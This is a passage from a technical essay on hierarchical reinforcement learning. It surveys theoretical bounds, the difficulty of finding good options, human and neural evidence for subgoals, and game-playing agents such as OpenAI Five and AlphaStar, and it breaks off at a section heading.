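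Options are also more flexible than they appear in the equation. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can plan as if it will finish every option, then improve on that plan while acting by interrupting an option as soon as another looks better. They also show that an agent can learn about several options from the same experience, as long as its actions were consistent with those options. For example, someone walking to the kitchen also learns about walking to any room beyond it.

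### Errors over a hundred steps

An agent that knows what to do can still fail a long task because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If it has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it gets through 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. LeCun applied the same formula to tokens. A constant failure rate is a simplification, but the philosopher Toby Ord has found that it fits some measurements of AI agents fairly well.

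Now suppose the agent divides the task into ten blocks of ten steps, checks whether each block worked, and retries it once if it did not. One attempt at a block succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. Both attempts fail with probability 0.096², or about 0.9%. All ten blocks therefore succeed with probability 0.991¹⁰, or about 91%. The agent repeats about one block in ten, so this improvement requires roughly 10% more steps.

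The calculation assumes that the checks are perfect, that a failed block leaves the situation as it was, and that a retry is no more likely to fail than the first attempt. If the agent notices only half of its failures, or notices them all but can undo only half, its overall success rate falls to 58%. If it can notice none or undo none, the rate is 37%, the same as without dividing the task.

Real tasks often break these assumptions. Liu's lecture notes, *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways that checking whether a subgoal is finished can mislead an agent. If the agent wrongly believes that the subgoal is unfinished, it may keep pursuing it forever. If it wrongly believes that the subgoal is finished, it starts the next stage without the result that stage depends on. An agent can avoid relying on the check by choosing a new subgoal after a fixed number of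 steps, but a long interval delays its recovery from a bad subgoal. Timing also affects which mistakes it can undo. A traveller who booked the wrong date may be able to change it for free if they reread the confirmation that evening, but if they only notice at the gate, they can't catch the flight.

The improvement comes from checking and retrying, which a flat agent could also learn to do. An agent that could perfectly check every step and retry each failed step once would complete the 100 steps 99% of the time. Subgoals help because most single steps give an agent nothing to check. One footstep on the way to the airport is neither right nor wrong, but the agent can easily confirm that it has arrived at the right terminal.

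### Long horizons need not require many more attempts

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed an open problem about how learning gets harder as the horizon grows. They measured difficulty by the number of episodes, or complete attempts at a task, that an agent needs. They capped the total reward per episode at 1 so that longer tasks would not look harder just because they offered more reward. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the horizon. Every learning method known at the time fitted this conjecture.

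Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved the conjecture that the number of episodes needed must grow polynomially with the horizon. Their flat learner needs a number of episodes that grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon. Lengthening a task from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles that logarithm.

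The proof begins with a list of policies long enough to contain a nearly optimal one for any problem of a given size. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of its length, because the agent does not have to try every policy in the real environment. Instead, the agent stores the outcome of each action it takes in each state and tests a new policy by stringing stored outcomes together into a simulated episode. It returns to the real environment only when it is too likely to run out of stored outcomes.

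This method takes exponential computing time. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found a practical replacement that runs in polynomial time. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is how far the agent's average reward may fall short of the best possible. Even in contextual bandits, where every episode lasts a single step, no method can guarantee success with fewer than about SA/ε² episodes. So when ε is small, a long horizon adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed even the logarithm of the horizon while keeping the same leading term.

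Part of the explanation is that longer episodes give the agent more to learn from. An attempt of 10,000 steps contains 100 times as many actions and observations as one of 100 steps, so the total amount of experience still grows with episode length even though the number of attempts needed barely increases. This also depends on the environment's rules staying the same from step to step. If they change during an episode, what the agent learns at step 10 may be useless at step 500. Zhou and colleagues note that, in general, the number of attempts must then grow somewhat with the length of the episode.

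The number of states, S, is the more serious limit. All three methods are tabular, which means they keep separate records for every state. This is fine for the 20-state lock, where S²A is 1,600. But a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and a robot's camera has far more. The number of states can also grow with the horizon. If the correct next action depends on everything the agent has done so far, each history is a separate state, and 20 steps with four actions again produce about 4²⁰, or a trillion, of them. Zhou and colleagues' bound removes the logarithm but adds a term of S⁸A³, which is 1.6 trillion even for the 20-state lock. That is an upper bound, so a real learner might need far less experience.

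Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, extended results of this kind to problems with too many states to list. The problem must be linear, meaning that the rewards and the probabilities of each next state are weighted sums of a known set of features. The bound then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But somebody has to supply the features or the agent has to discover them, so the difficulty moves from long horizons to something very like concept learning.

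A limit on the number of episodes also doesn't limit computation, since even a fast tabular planner has to work through every state, usually many times. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) treats this as the main reason to have options, and describes good options as those that let an agent with limited computing time learn and plan faster.

So a long horizon alone does not make flat learning infeasible, and the case for hierarchy being necessary has to rest on something else, such as the number of states or the amount of computation. Defenders of scaling can reply that a large neural network does not store states separately and can generalise between similar ones. They may well be right, but the bounds do not cover such networks and so can't show that a flat network would learn to arrange a whole trip with a realistic amount of training.

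### When a hierarchy provably helps

Hierarchy has a provable advantage in environments made of a few types of repeating parts. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that collects rubbish in a building. The building has many floors but only a few types of floor, and each floor has many rooms but only a few types of room. The robot can apply what it learns in one room to every other room of the same type.

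Their result concerns regret, the total reward an agent misses while learning. Let S be the total number of states, M the number of states in the largest part (including the states just outside its exits), and K the number of different kinds of part. A 2013 bound on regret over T episodes grows with S√T for the same learning method without hierarchical knowledge. With that knowledge, the bound grows with M√K√T. Suppose a building has 200 rooms of about 50 states each, and four kinds of room. Then S is about 10,000 and M√K is about 50 × 2 = 100. The hierarchical bound is 100 times smaller, and because both bounds grow with √T, it guarantees a given average performance after one ten-thousandth as many episodes. But much of that gap may come from the older proof. Once there are many episodes, Zhang, Ji and Du's bound for learning without hierarchical knowledge grows only with √S, which is also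 about 100 here. A sharper proof might improve the hierarchical bound too, since the agent has only about MK = 200 different states to learn about.

Whatever its size, the saving in experience comes from a concept, the knowledge of which rooms are of the same kind, and does not depend on options. With that knowledge, the agent in the proof can plan over individual actions as a flat agent does. Wen and colleagues use options to reduce the computation needed for planning. Their planner works out a few ways of leaving each kind of room, treats each as an option, and then plans only over the doorways. If every room in the example has two doors and actions have predictable results, this takes roughly a thousandth of the computation with no loss in quality.

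The savings shrink if rooms have many exits, because the agent may need a different option for each combination of exit values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of exits. If the agent has too few options, it loses a little reward in every episode, however much experience it gets. Wen and colleagues also assume the agent knows from the start how to divide the building and which parts match.

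Comparing two upper bounds doesn't rule out that flat learners do much better than their guarantee. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rules this out for one family of tasks. A learner without the hierarchy has an expected regret of at least about 2^(W/2) × √(H²N), where H is the horizon, N is the number of episodes and W is the length of a stretch within the task. With W = 40, the first factor is about a million. A learner with the right hierarchy avoids this factor because it needs to plan only at steps 0 and W + 1. This is consistent with the horizon-free results, because their √S becomes 2^(W/2) if the number of states, S, doubles at every step. The paper also describes tasks that seem to fit the hierarchy but in which an agent that relies on it loses reward in proportion to the horizon.

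*Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) likewise proves that ready-made options can greatly reduce regret in some simple cases. Proofs are harder when an agent learns its skills and its high-level policy at the same time, because the results of each high-level choice keep changing as the skills improve. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the number of episodes such an agent needs in a grid of rooms and similar problems. When rewards are rare, the bound depends on the number of rooms only through the number of high-level choices in an episode. Without that restriction on rewards, the bound is better than the one for flat learning only if the number of rooms is greater than the square of the number of steps in a subtask, which means more than 100 rooms for ten-step subtasks.

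They also ran the method on grids of 4 to 324 rooms, with nine squares in each room. The number of episodes the method needed to certify a good policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat method became too slow to run at 121 rooms, but it was quicker to certify its answer on the smallest grids.

With two levels of learning, a skill can score almost perfectly on its subtask and still take the agent to the wrong place. For example, a subtask might give a reward of 1 for leaving a room by the left-hand door and 0.99 for leaving by the right-hand door. A skill that always uses the right-hand door earns 99% of the maximum reward but takes the agent to the wrong room every time. To rule this out, the proof by Jonsson and colleagues requires that a skill with a nearly perfect score also ends up in nearly the right places. Every example they know that meets this condition has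 subtasks whose best policy always ends in one particular state, which is roughly true of opening a door but not of finding a good hotel.

Even when it works, their method finds only the best policy that the given hierarchy allows, which usually differs from the best policy overall. The designer supplies the rooms, the subtasks and the rewards for completing them. These proofs therefore show why a good hierarchy is useful, much as the experiments of the 1990s did, but they don't show where it comes from.

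### Why the best options are hard to find

In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied how to find the smallest set of options that lets a standard planner finish within a given number of rounds. They proved that this problem is NP-hard for the simplest kind of option, a shortcut from one particular state to another, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

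The proof uses a well-known problem called set cover. For example, a city might want to build as few fire stations as possible while keeping every street within five minutes of one. Each possible site covers some of the streets, the sites overlap in what they cover, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check. Choosing shortcuts poses the same problem, because each one speeds up planning for some states and the goal is to find the fewest that together do so for all of them.

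Even a roughly optimal set of options can be hard to find. If actions have predictable results, an efficient method can find a set at most about log n times as large as the smallest one, where n is the size of the problem, and under standard assumptions it can't do much better. If results are partly random, no efficient method can guarantee much better than the trivial solution of keeping every candidate option. The problem is no easier when one set of options must serve many tasks.

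Finding the best hierarchy for a single small task can be harder than solving the task, because a planner can find the optimal policy in polynomial time. Jinnai and colleagues say that even their approximate methods take more computation than solving the task, and they recommend using these methods to evaluate other ways of choosing options. This strengthens the point that discovering options is worth the computation only if they are reused.

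NP-hardness is weaker evidence against hierarchical agents than it sounds. It concerns finding the best set of options in the worst case, while an agent needs only a decent set for the environments it meets. Finding the best weights for even a tiny neural network is also NP-hard, and training works anyway. The result also concerns planning, and Jinnai and colleagues caution that the options that help an agent plan may not be the ones that help it learn. The proof is consistent with a large network finding useful skills during ordinary training. In practice, an agent has to rely on rules of thumb, such as looking for bottlenecks, and these will sometimes lead to poor options.

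*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) describes one way that methods for discovering subgoals choose them badly. Most of these methods define a subgoal by every feature of a state at once, such as being at the door with the lamp on, the radio off and the cup on the table. An option with such a subgoal works only in a narrow region, so the agent keeps adding options until it has too many to handle. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion complete descriptions of a state, but only 60 subgoals that concern a single feature, such as "door open" or "lamp off".

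Every useless option makes each decision harder, as in the search for a 20-step sequence. Bagaria and colleagues had their agent pick a small set of relevant features for each subgoal, and the resulting options could be used in more situations and sped up exploration. Dietterich's MAXQ learner also had to ignore irrelevant details to benefit fully from its subtasks.

### What short pieces of experience leave out

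Many systems shorten the horizon more crudely, by cutting recorded experience into short pieces and training on each piece separately. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) study this approach for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that it can discard information the agent needs to find the best policy, and that no amount of data makes up for the loss.

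Their simplest example is a choice between left and right, followed by a long corridor. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the far end only if it chose left. If the training pieces are shorter than the corridor and all begin after the choice, none of them contains both the choice and its result. The pieces also all look alike, so the agent cannot learn from them to choose left.

Short pieces can also mislead a learner. In another of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 point at each step and a patient action earns nothing, but taking even one greedy action leads to a large penalty at the end. With 11 steps and a penalty of 100, an agent that is always greedy finishes with −89 points and one that is always patient finishes with 0. A learner that counts only the points within each piece will still choose the greedy action.

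The proof is sound but narrow, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that the learner never connects a choice with its outcome. Training options with the value equation avoids this problem in principle. It also divides experience into pieces, but the term γ^k max Q(s′, o′) includes an estimate of all the reward that comes after a piece ends.

That works only if the description of s′ includes whatever will matter later. In Nidadala and Guthi's remaining example, one corridor leads to a reward and another leads to nothing, but the learner's internal description makes them look the same. The traveller's agent could make the same mistake by describing the situation after booking as "has a ticket". It would then give the right and wrong bookings the same value, and could never learn from the trouble at the gate to choose the date more carefully. It can learn this if its description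 is "has a ticket for the 14th". LeCun's proposal to plan far ahead with coarser descriptions carries the same risk, because a coarse description might drop a detail as small as a single digit in a date.

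## Evidence from people and animals

People are the only undisputed human-level agents, and they seem to act through subgoals. Someone making tea fills a kettle, boils it and fetches a cup, without planning each finger movement. But watching them doesn't show whether their brains use anything like options, because a flat policy could produce the same actions. Researchers have therefore looked for hierarchy in brain activity and in the choices people make when they plan.

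### A proposed map of options in the brain

Neuroscientists explain much of animal learning with flat RL. In the usual account, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward the animal just received, s′ is its new state, and V(s) is the reward it expects from state s onward. A positive error makes the animal more likely to repeat the action it just took, and a negative error makes it less likely to.

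Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009), in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, asked what a brain would need in addition to learn with options. They listed four things and proposed a place for each:

| What options require | Proposed brain area | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A record of which option is running | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Cells there represent whole sets of rules linking situations to responses |
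| A policy for each option | Dorsolateral striatum | In rats, different cells fire for the same grooming movement in different contexts |
| A separate forecast of reward for each option | Orbitofrontal cortex | Its estimates of value change when an animal changes strategy |
| A memory of the forecast made when the option began | Orbitofrontal cortex | Activity that predicts reward lasts through long stretches of a task |

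All of this evidence is older than the proposal, and other theories could explain it too. The rat result fits the proposal especially well. Some cells fired when a rat made a grooming movement as part of a full grooming sequence, and others fired when it made the same movement by itself, as one would expect if two policies shared a movement. But the grooming sequence is probably innate, so the result is evidence about how a brain runs an option, not how it discovers one.

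Botvinick and colleagues also point out where people depart from strict hierarchy. The way a person picks up a pencil depends on whether they are about to write or erase, while a standard "pick up pencil" option would run the same way in both cases. Spreading jam on bread, mustard on a hot dog and icing on a cake are similar tasks, but three separate options could not share what the tasks have in common. If people have options, those options are more flexible than the formal definition allows.

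### Testing for a subgoal signal

Researchers use the term "pseudo-reward" for the reward an agent gets for reaching a subgoal, because the subgoal may be worth nothing in itself. If the brain uses pseudo-reward, it should register an error when a surprise changes the distance to the subgoal but not to the goal. Flat RL does not predict this error.

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) tested this with a delivery game. Participants used a joystick to steer a truck to a package and then to a house. On two thirds of the trips, the package jumped to a new position on an ellipse with the truck and the house as its foci. Every point on such an ellipse gives the same total distance from truck to package to house, so the researchers could move the package farther from the truck without lengthening the delivery.

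The model used a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Suppose the package is 8 steps away and the whole delivery takes 17. Completing the delivery is then worth 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, and reaching the package is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, in pseudo-reward. If the package jumps to 14 steps away and the total stays at 17, the value of the delivery does not change, but the value of reaching the package falls to about 0.23. A flat learner therefore has no prediction error, while a hierarchical learner has a large negative one.

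The brain recordings fit the hierarchical prediction. In nine people wearing scalp electrodes, a jump that moved the package farther away produced a more negative voltage than a jump that changed neither distance. The signal resembled the one that follows an ordinary disappointing result, though it peaked later. In brain scans of 30 other people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with the size of the predicted error. When the package jumped closer for a third group of 14 people, activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpectedly good rewards.

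Flat RL could explain these results if participants enjoyed getting the package. To check, the researchers asked another 22 people to choose between two packages. These participants strongly preferred the one with the shorter total route, and the distance from truck to package had almost no effect on their choices. So reaching the package does not seem to have been rewarding in itself.

Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, later found that activity in much the same frontal region also rose when the package jumped closer (*Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*). The region therefore seems to respond to how surprising a change is, not to whether it is good or bad, which a learner also needs to know. This time, with 30 participants, the nucleus accumbens showed no response. In a second experiment,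 each jump changed the distances to both the package and the house. The researchers expected a signal for each but found only the one for the house. They suggest that people may attend to one level at a time, or that the experiment was too weak to detect the signal for the package.

The brain can probably track progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards a reward. It is much less certain that the brain uses this signal to learn skills. Participants in the 2011 study already knew how to play, so there was no learning to measure.

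### How people divide a task

Behavioral experiments have tested which subgoals people choose. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) defined the best hierarchy as the one that would let an agent solve all the tasks it might face with the fewest trial-and-error attempts on average. In their examples, this hierarchy usually divides the environment at bottlenecks, so they predicted that people would do the same.

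Forty participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map, only by practising which three locations were next to each one. They then chose where to put a bus stop that would save them steps on later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they picked the two locations at the town's bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others. The bus stop question may have prompted them to look for a central place, so in the next experiment the researchers instead asked ten people to name any one location on the shortest route between two others. People still tended to name the bottleneck.

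The preference also appeared in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The best hierarchy divides this puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing between regions once and the other twice. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly took the solution with one crossing and seven mostly took the other, so the preference was far from universal.

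Tomov, Yagati and colleagues predicted in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020) that people's past tasks would also affect how they divide up a place. Participants travelled on a ring of ten subway stations with no bottlenecks, practising trips from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, mixed with random trips. They then made a new trip from 6 to 1, which takes five steps in either direction but crosses one boundary between the practised stretches if they go through 5 and two if they go through 7. If they had come to think of each stretch as a unit, they should prefer to go through 5, and 58 of 87 people set off that way.

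The researchers then removed station 10, which made the route through 7 one step shorter. After similar practice, 53 of 78 people still started on the longer route. Botvinick and colleagues had seen a similar mistake in a simulated agent with ready-made options for reaching the doorways. When a shortcut opened between two rooms, the agent ended up never using it and averaged 11.8 steps, while a flat agent averaged 9.7. People seem to get the drawbacks of hierarchy along with the benefits, which is better evidence that they use a hierarchy than good performance would be.

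In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues predicted that people choose subgoals that reduce planning time without making their routes much longer. They tested 806 people on 30 different layouts, more than any earlier study of this kind. This account fitted people's choices better than rival theories of the ideal choice did, but a simple rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, fitted them best. The theory helps explain why this rule works.

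None of this requires a dedicated mechanism for finding subgoals. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks with no built-in levels or subgoals to produce shortest routes through the same 30 layouts. When several routes were equally short, the networks more often produced those through places that lie on many shortest routes, even though the alternatives had appeared equally often in training. The effect was small but consistent, and it did not appear in networks trained on random walks. Producing certain routes more often is not the same as planning in stages, and the networks had correct routes to copy. Still, people could have acquired their favourite subgoals similarly, by practising finding efficient routes.

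### Whether limited memory explains human hierarchy

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, which may explain why they use subgoals. A flat planner that searches outward from its starting point has to remember every place it has yet to explore. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a billion places arranged in nine levels, with ten items in each group. A hierarchical planner can work out its first few steps with about 10 + 9 = 19 units of memory, while a flat one needs about a billion. A computer with room for a billion items might not need the hierarchy.

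Some evidence supports this explanation. When Tomov and colleagues repeated the nine-station experiment with the whole map on the screen, the share of people who started out the longer way fell from 68% to 44%. The researchers suggest that people could easily plan such a simple trip without a hierarchy. However, the visible map also helped people who had never learned the layout properly, so memory for the plan may not fully explain the drop. The 44% is also still well above the share among people who had practised only random trips, about 25%, so old habits of grouping mattered even with the map in view.

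In *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences*, Wu (2025) reports that people learning sequences also save memory by picking out abstract patterns, which they carry over to new sequences. If limited memory encourages this abstraction, it may encourage concept learning as well as hierarchy.

But planning also takes time, however much memory an agent has. Correa and colleagues count only running time in their model, and good subgoals still reduce it with some search methods. On an open grid, for example, about 840 squares lie within 20 steps of a starting point and about 220 lie within ten. Two ten-step searches, one to a halfway point and one from there to the goal, therefore cover about 440 squares instead of 840. However, an agent that wanders at random does worse with a halfway point, because it might otherwise have reached the goal without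 passing through that point.

More memory would not solve credit assignment, because even a complete record of a traveller's movements doesn't show which one caused a problem at the airport gate. Limited memory probably explains why people use subgoals even for small problems that a computer could solve without them, but it doesn't explain well why people use them to plan a trip abroad.

### Omniglot and learning from one example

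The best-known comparison of how people and machines learn new concepts uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one image of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet.

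The researchers gave the same task to a program called Bayesian Program Learning. It represents a character as a short procedure for drawing it, made up of pen strokes, the parts of each stroke and the relations between strokes, such as one starting halfway along another. Given one image, the program looks for procedures that could plausibly have produced it, then checks how well they account for each of the 20 candidates. It had learned which strokes and relations are common by training on recordings of people drawing characters in 30 other alphabets.

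| Learner | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Neural network designed for comparing pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |
| Bayesian Program Learning without reusable parts | 14.0% |

The ablation in the last row supports Lake's wider argument that people build new concepts from old parts. The program could also draw new examples of a character, and judges asked to tell these from people's drawings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better when the program made up new characters to suit an alphabet. This is a modest kind of concept invention, since the new characters only had to look right and did not have to be useful.

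Recognizing characters soon turned out not to require built-in strokes. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), by Pranav Shyam, Shubham Gupta and Ambedkar Dukkipati, reported an error rate of 1.5% with a neural network that learned from pixels alone. But *The Omniglot Challenge*, a 2019 review by Lake and his co-authors, found that neural networks had made much less progress on the other tasks, such as drawing and inventing characters. Lake's team had wanted one system that could do all of these tasks with the same knowledge of a character, as a person can.

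### What people inherit and what they learn from others

People in the Omniglot experiment drew on years of reading and writing, and on a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The program also had prior knowledge, from the 30 alphabets it had trained on and its built-in representation of strokes. The experiment fairly compares how quickly two prepared learners pick up a new character, but it doesn't show how much experience each would need starting from scratch.

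It is harder to say whether evolution counts as design or as pretraining. A human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes of data, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify most of what an adult knows. It can pass on a way of learning, some drives and a rough plan of the brain, which makes evolution more like designing an agent than pretraining it. That favours the weaker built-in reading, on which an agent needs a procedure for finding skills but not the skills themselves. A defender of scaling could answer that this design came from trial and error on an enormous scale, without anyone deciding in advance that hierarchy was useful.

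People also get many of their subgoals from one another. Botvinick and colleagues note that children and adults readily infer other people's goals and subgoals by watching them. A child who learns to cook from a parent has not solved the option discovery problem, and neither has a language model that learns recipes from text. Children find some skills for themselves, though. A child who turns on a light by accident may keep repeating the action, which resembles an RL method that turns surprising events into subgoals. The participants in Solway's town also found its bottleneck without help, but they had only ten locations to learn.

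The human evidence supports the claim that hierarchy and reusable concepts are useful, and it shows that a human-level agent can rely on both. It is much weaker evidence that every such agent needs them, because people can hold little in mind at once and have only one lifetime to learn. A machine with different limits could succeed with a different design.

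## Game-playing systems trained without built-in hierarchy

In 2018 and 2019, two agents without built-in hierarchy reached the top human level in video games that take thousands of decisions to finish. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league in StarCraft II. Many researchers had expected such long games to require hierarchy, so these results were the strongest early evidence that designers do not have to build it in. Most current agents start from a language model, but these older systems remain useful evidence because neither learned from human text, so their abilities cannot have come from written plans.

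### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character who becomes stronger over a game of about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times per second, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes and picked every action directly.

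In a June 2018 progress report, OpenAI wrote that its researchers, like most of the field, had expected such long horizons to require new advances such as HRL. By then the agent was beating amateur teams, and they concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". They trained it with a scaled-up version of proximal policy optimization, a standard method that makes successful actions more likely but limits how much the policy changes in one update. The agent played 80% of its games against the current version of itself and 20% against past versions.

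*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained over ten months. The network updates alone, which made up about 30% of the cost, took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. In April 2019 the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. Later that month it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. The researchers then trained a new agent from scratch with the final settings. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days to reach a win rate of over 98% against the original.

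The discount factor γ had to be very close to 1 for the end of a game to influence early decisions. During the 2018 run, the researchers gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the half-life of a future reward's weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. In the final agent, γ was about 0.99984, giving a half-life of nearly ten minutes. A reward 1,000 steps away kept 85% of its value, while at γ = 0.99 it would have kept almost none. Berner and colleagues also continued training a skilled agent with several different values of γ. Longer half-lives, up to about eight minutes, made it win more often, though with diminishing returns. The last increase in the main run may have been unnecessary, because the agent they trained from scratch overtook the original with a half-life of only about four minutes.

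The learner relied mainly on the rewards from the next 20 or so steps and its own estimate of everything after that, and never traced a win directly back through 20,000 steps. Credit from an attack had to pass through a long chain of estimates to reach an action taken five minutes earlier. Park and colleagues measured this weakness on combination locks, but with sufficient fresh experience the chain evidently worked well enough here.

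The designers also gave the agent a lot of help, most importantly through its rewards. Winning was worth 5 points, but the agent also received between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, 6 for destroying a barracks and a little for each unit of gold, and it lost 1 for dying. All of these except the reward for winning shrank as the game went on. Towers and barracks are natural milestones on the way to the enemy's main building, so the designers had in effect given the agent a list of subgoals, though they hadn't built a separate level to pursue them.

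In a small experiment without these extra rewards, the agent was trained only on wins and losses. It learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155. A simple scripted program scored about 100, and the version that beat OG scored 254. On this scale, a side rated about 8 points higher than its opponent wins 80% of the time. A flat agent could therefore learn to play reasonably well from results alone, but nobody tested whether it could become a champion that way.

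The researchers also simplified the game for OpenAI Five. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, scripts bought its items and chose which abilities to improve, and it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of the screen image. The restriction on heroes was probably not decisive, since early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower. Exploration needed help too. Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, easily killed untrained heroes, so they learned to avoid it and never discovered that beating it was worthwhile. The researchers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game so that the heroes sometimes met a weak one.

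### Did OpenAI Five make plans?

An agent without built-in levels might still form subgoals inside its network. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for such subgoals by training small networks, called decoders, on the agent's internal memory. Each decoder learned to predict a future event, such as a hero helping to destroy a particular building. Its target was 1 just before the event and shrank with every step further back, so a high output meant the event was close.

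The decoders provided evidence of objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or about 225 to 675 decisions. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. Predictions generally became more accurate and reached further ahead as the agent trained, but they were sometimes wrong. In the second game, the decoders predicted that the team would next attack a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

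Raiman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that subgoals had emerged without any hierarchy in the design. The wrong predictions are only weak evidence against this interpretation, because a person would also change plans when a defender arrived. A more serious problem is that predicting an attack doesn't require access to a plan. A spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a tower can also predict an attack, and the agent's memory contains much of what a spectator sees. The decoders could also predict which buildings the opposing team would destroy, though the agent had not planned those attacks.

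The evidence would be much stronger if decoders trained only on the visible state of the game did worse, and if altering the agent's memory made the heroes attack a different building. Raiman and colleagues report neither test, so their result fits the idea that a flat agent learned to plan through subgoals but does not establish it.

The network also showed signs of concept learning. It represents each item, hero and action as a list of numbers. At the start of training, the lists for actions with similar uses were no more alike than any others, but they became much more alike as the agent played. The agent learned to group these actions because doing so helped it play, without anyone labelling them as similar. Defenders of scaling would expect this.

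### AlphaStar and its human games

In StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent that learned to play the game without hierarchical actions. A game takes thousands of actions over about ten minutes, and AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ choices for each one. Each action specified what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. After 44 days of training against a league of other agents, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

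AlphaStar did not start from scratch, because its designers thought that trial and error would miss whole strategies. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will lose more often at first because it does not know how to use them, so it will learn to avoid them. It is then extremely unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well.

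The designers used human games to get around this problem. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, after which it ranked above 84% of human players. During RL, the training penalized it for departing from what the imitating agent would do. In some training games, it also received a build order (the first 20 buildings and units to make) from a human game, and extra reward for following it.

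Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data contributed in a simplified experiment:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders and other game statistics | 1,540 |

RL without human data produced an agent weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. The experiment used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a small fraction of the full training, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Still, the designers considered the human data critical, and the scores in the table support that view.

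Much of AlphaStar's high-level strategy therefore probably came from people. While it was learning to follow a build order, it resembled a two-level system, with a human plan above and a learned policy below. But in its rated games, it received no build order and chose its own strategy. It also did more than copy people, since RL took it from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2% and the mix of units it built kept changing during training. AlphaStar is good evidence that a flat agent can carry out and improve long strategies, but weak evidence that it can discover them.

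OpenAI Five is better evidence on discovery than AlphaStar because it had no human games to imitate. AlphaStar, like today's language models, learned from human behaviour before RL began. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only where many human demonstrations exist, and that choosing which game statistics to use required knowledge of StarCraft.

### Systems that did use levels

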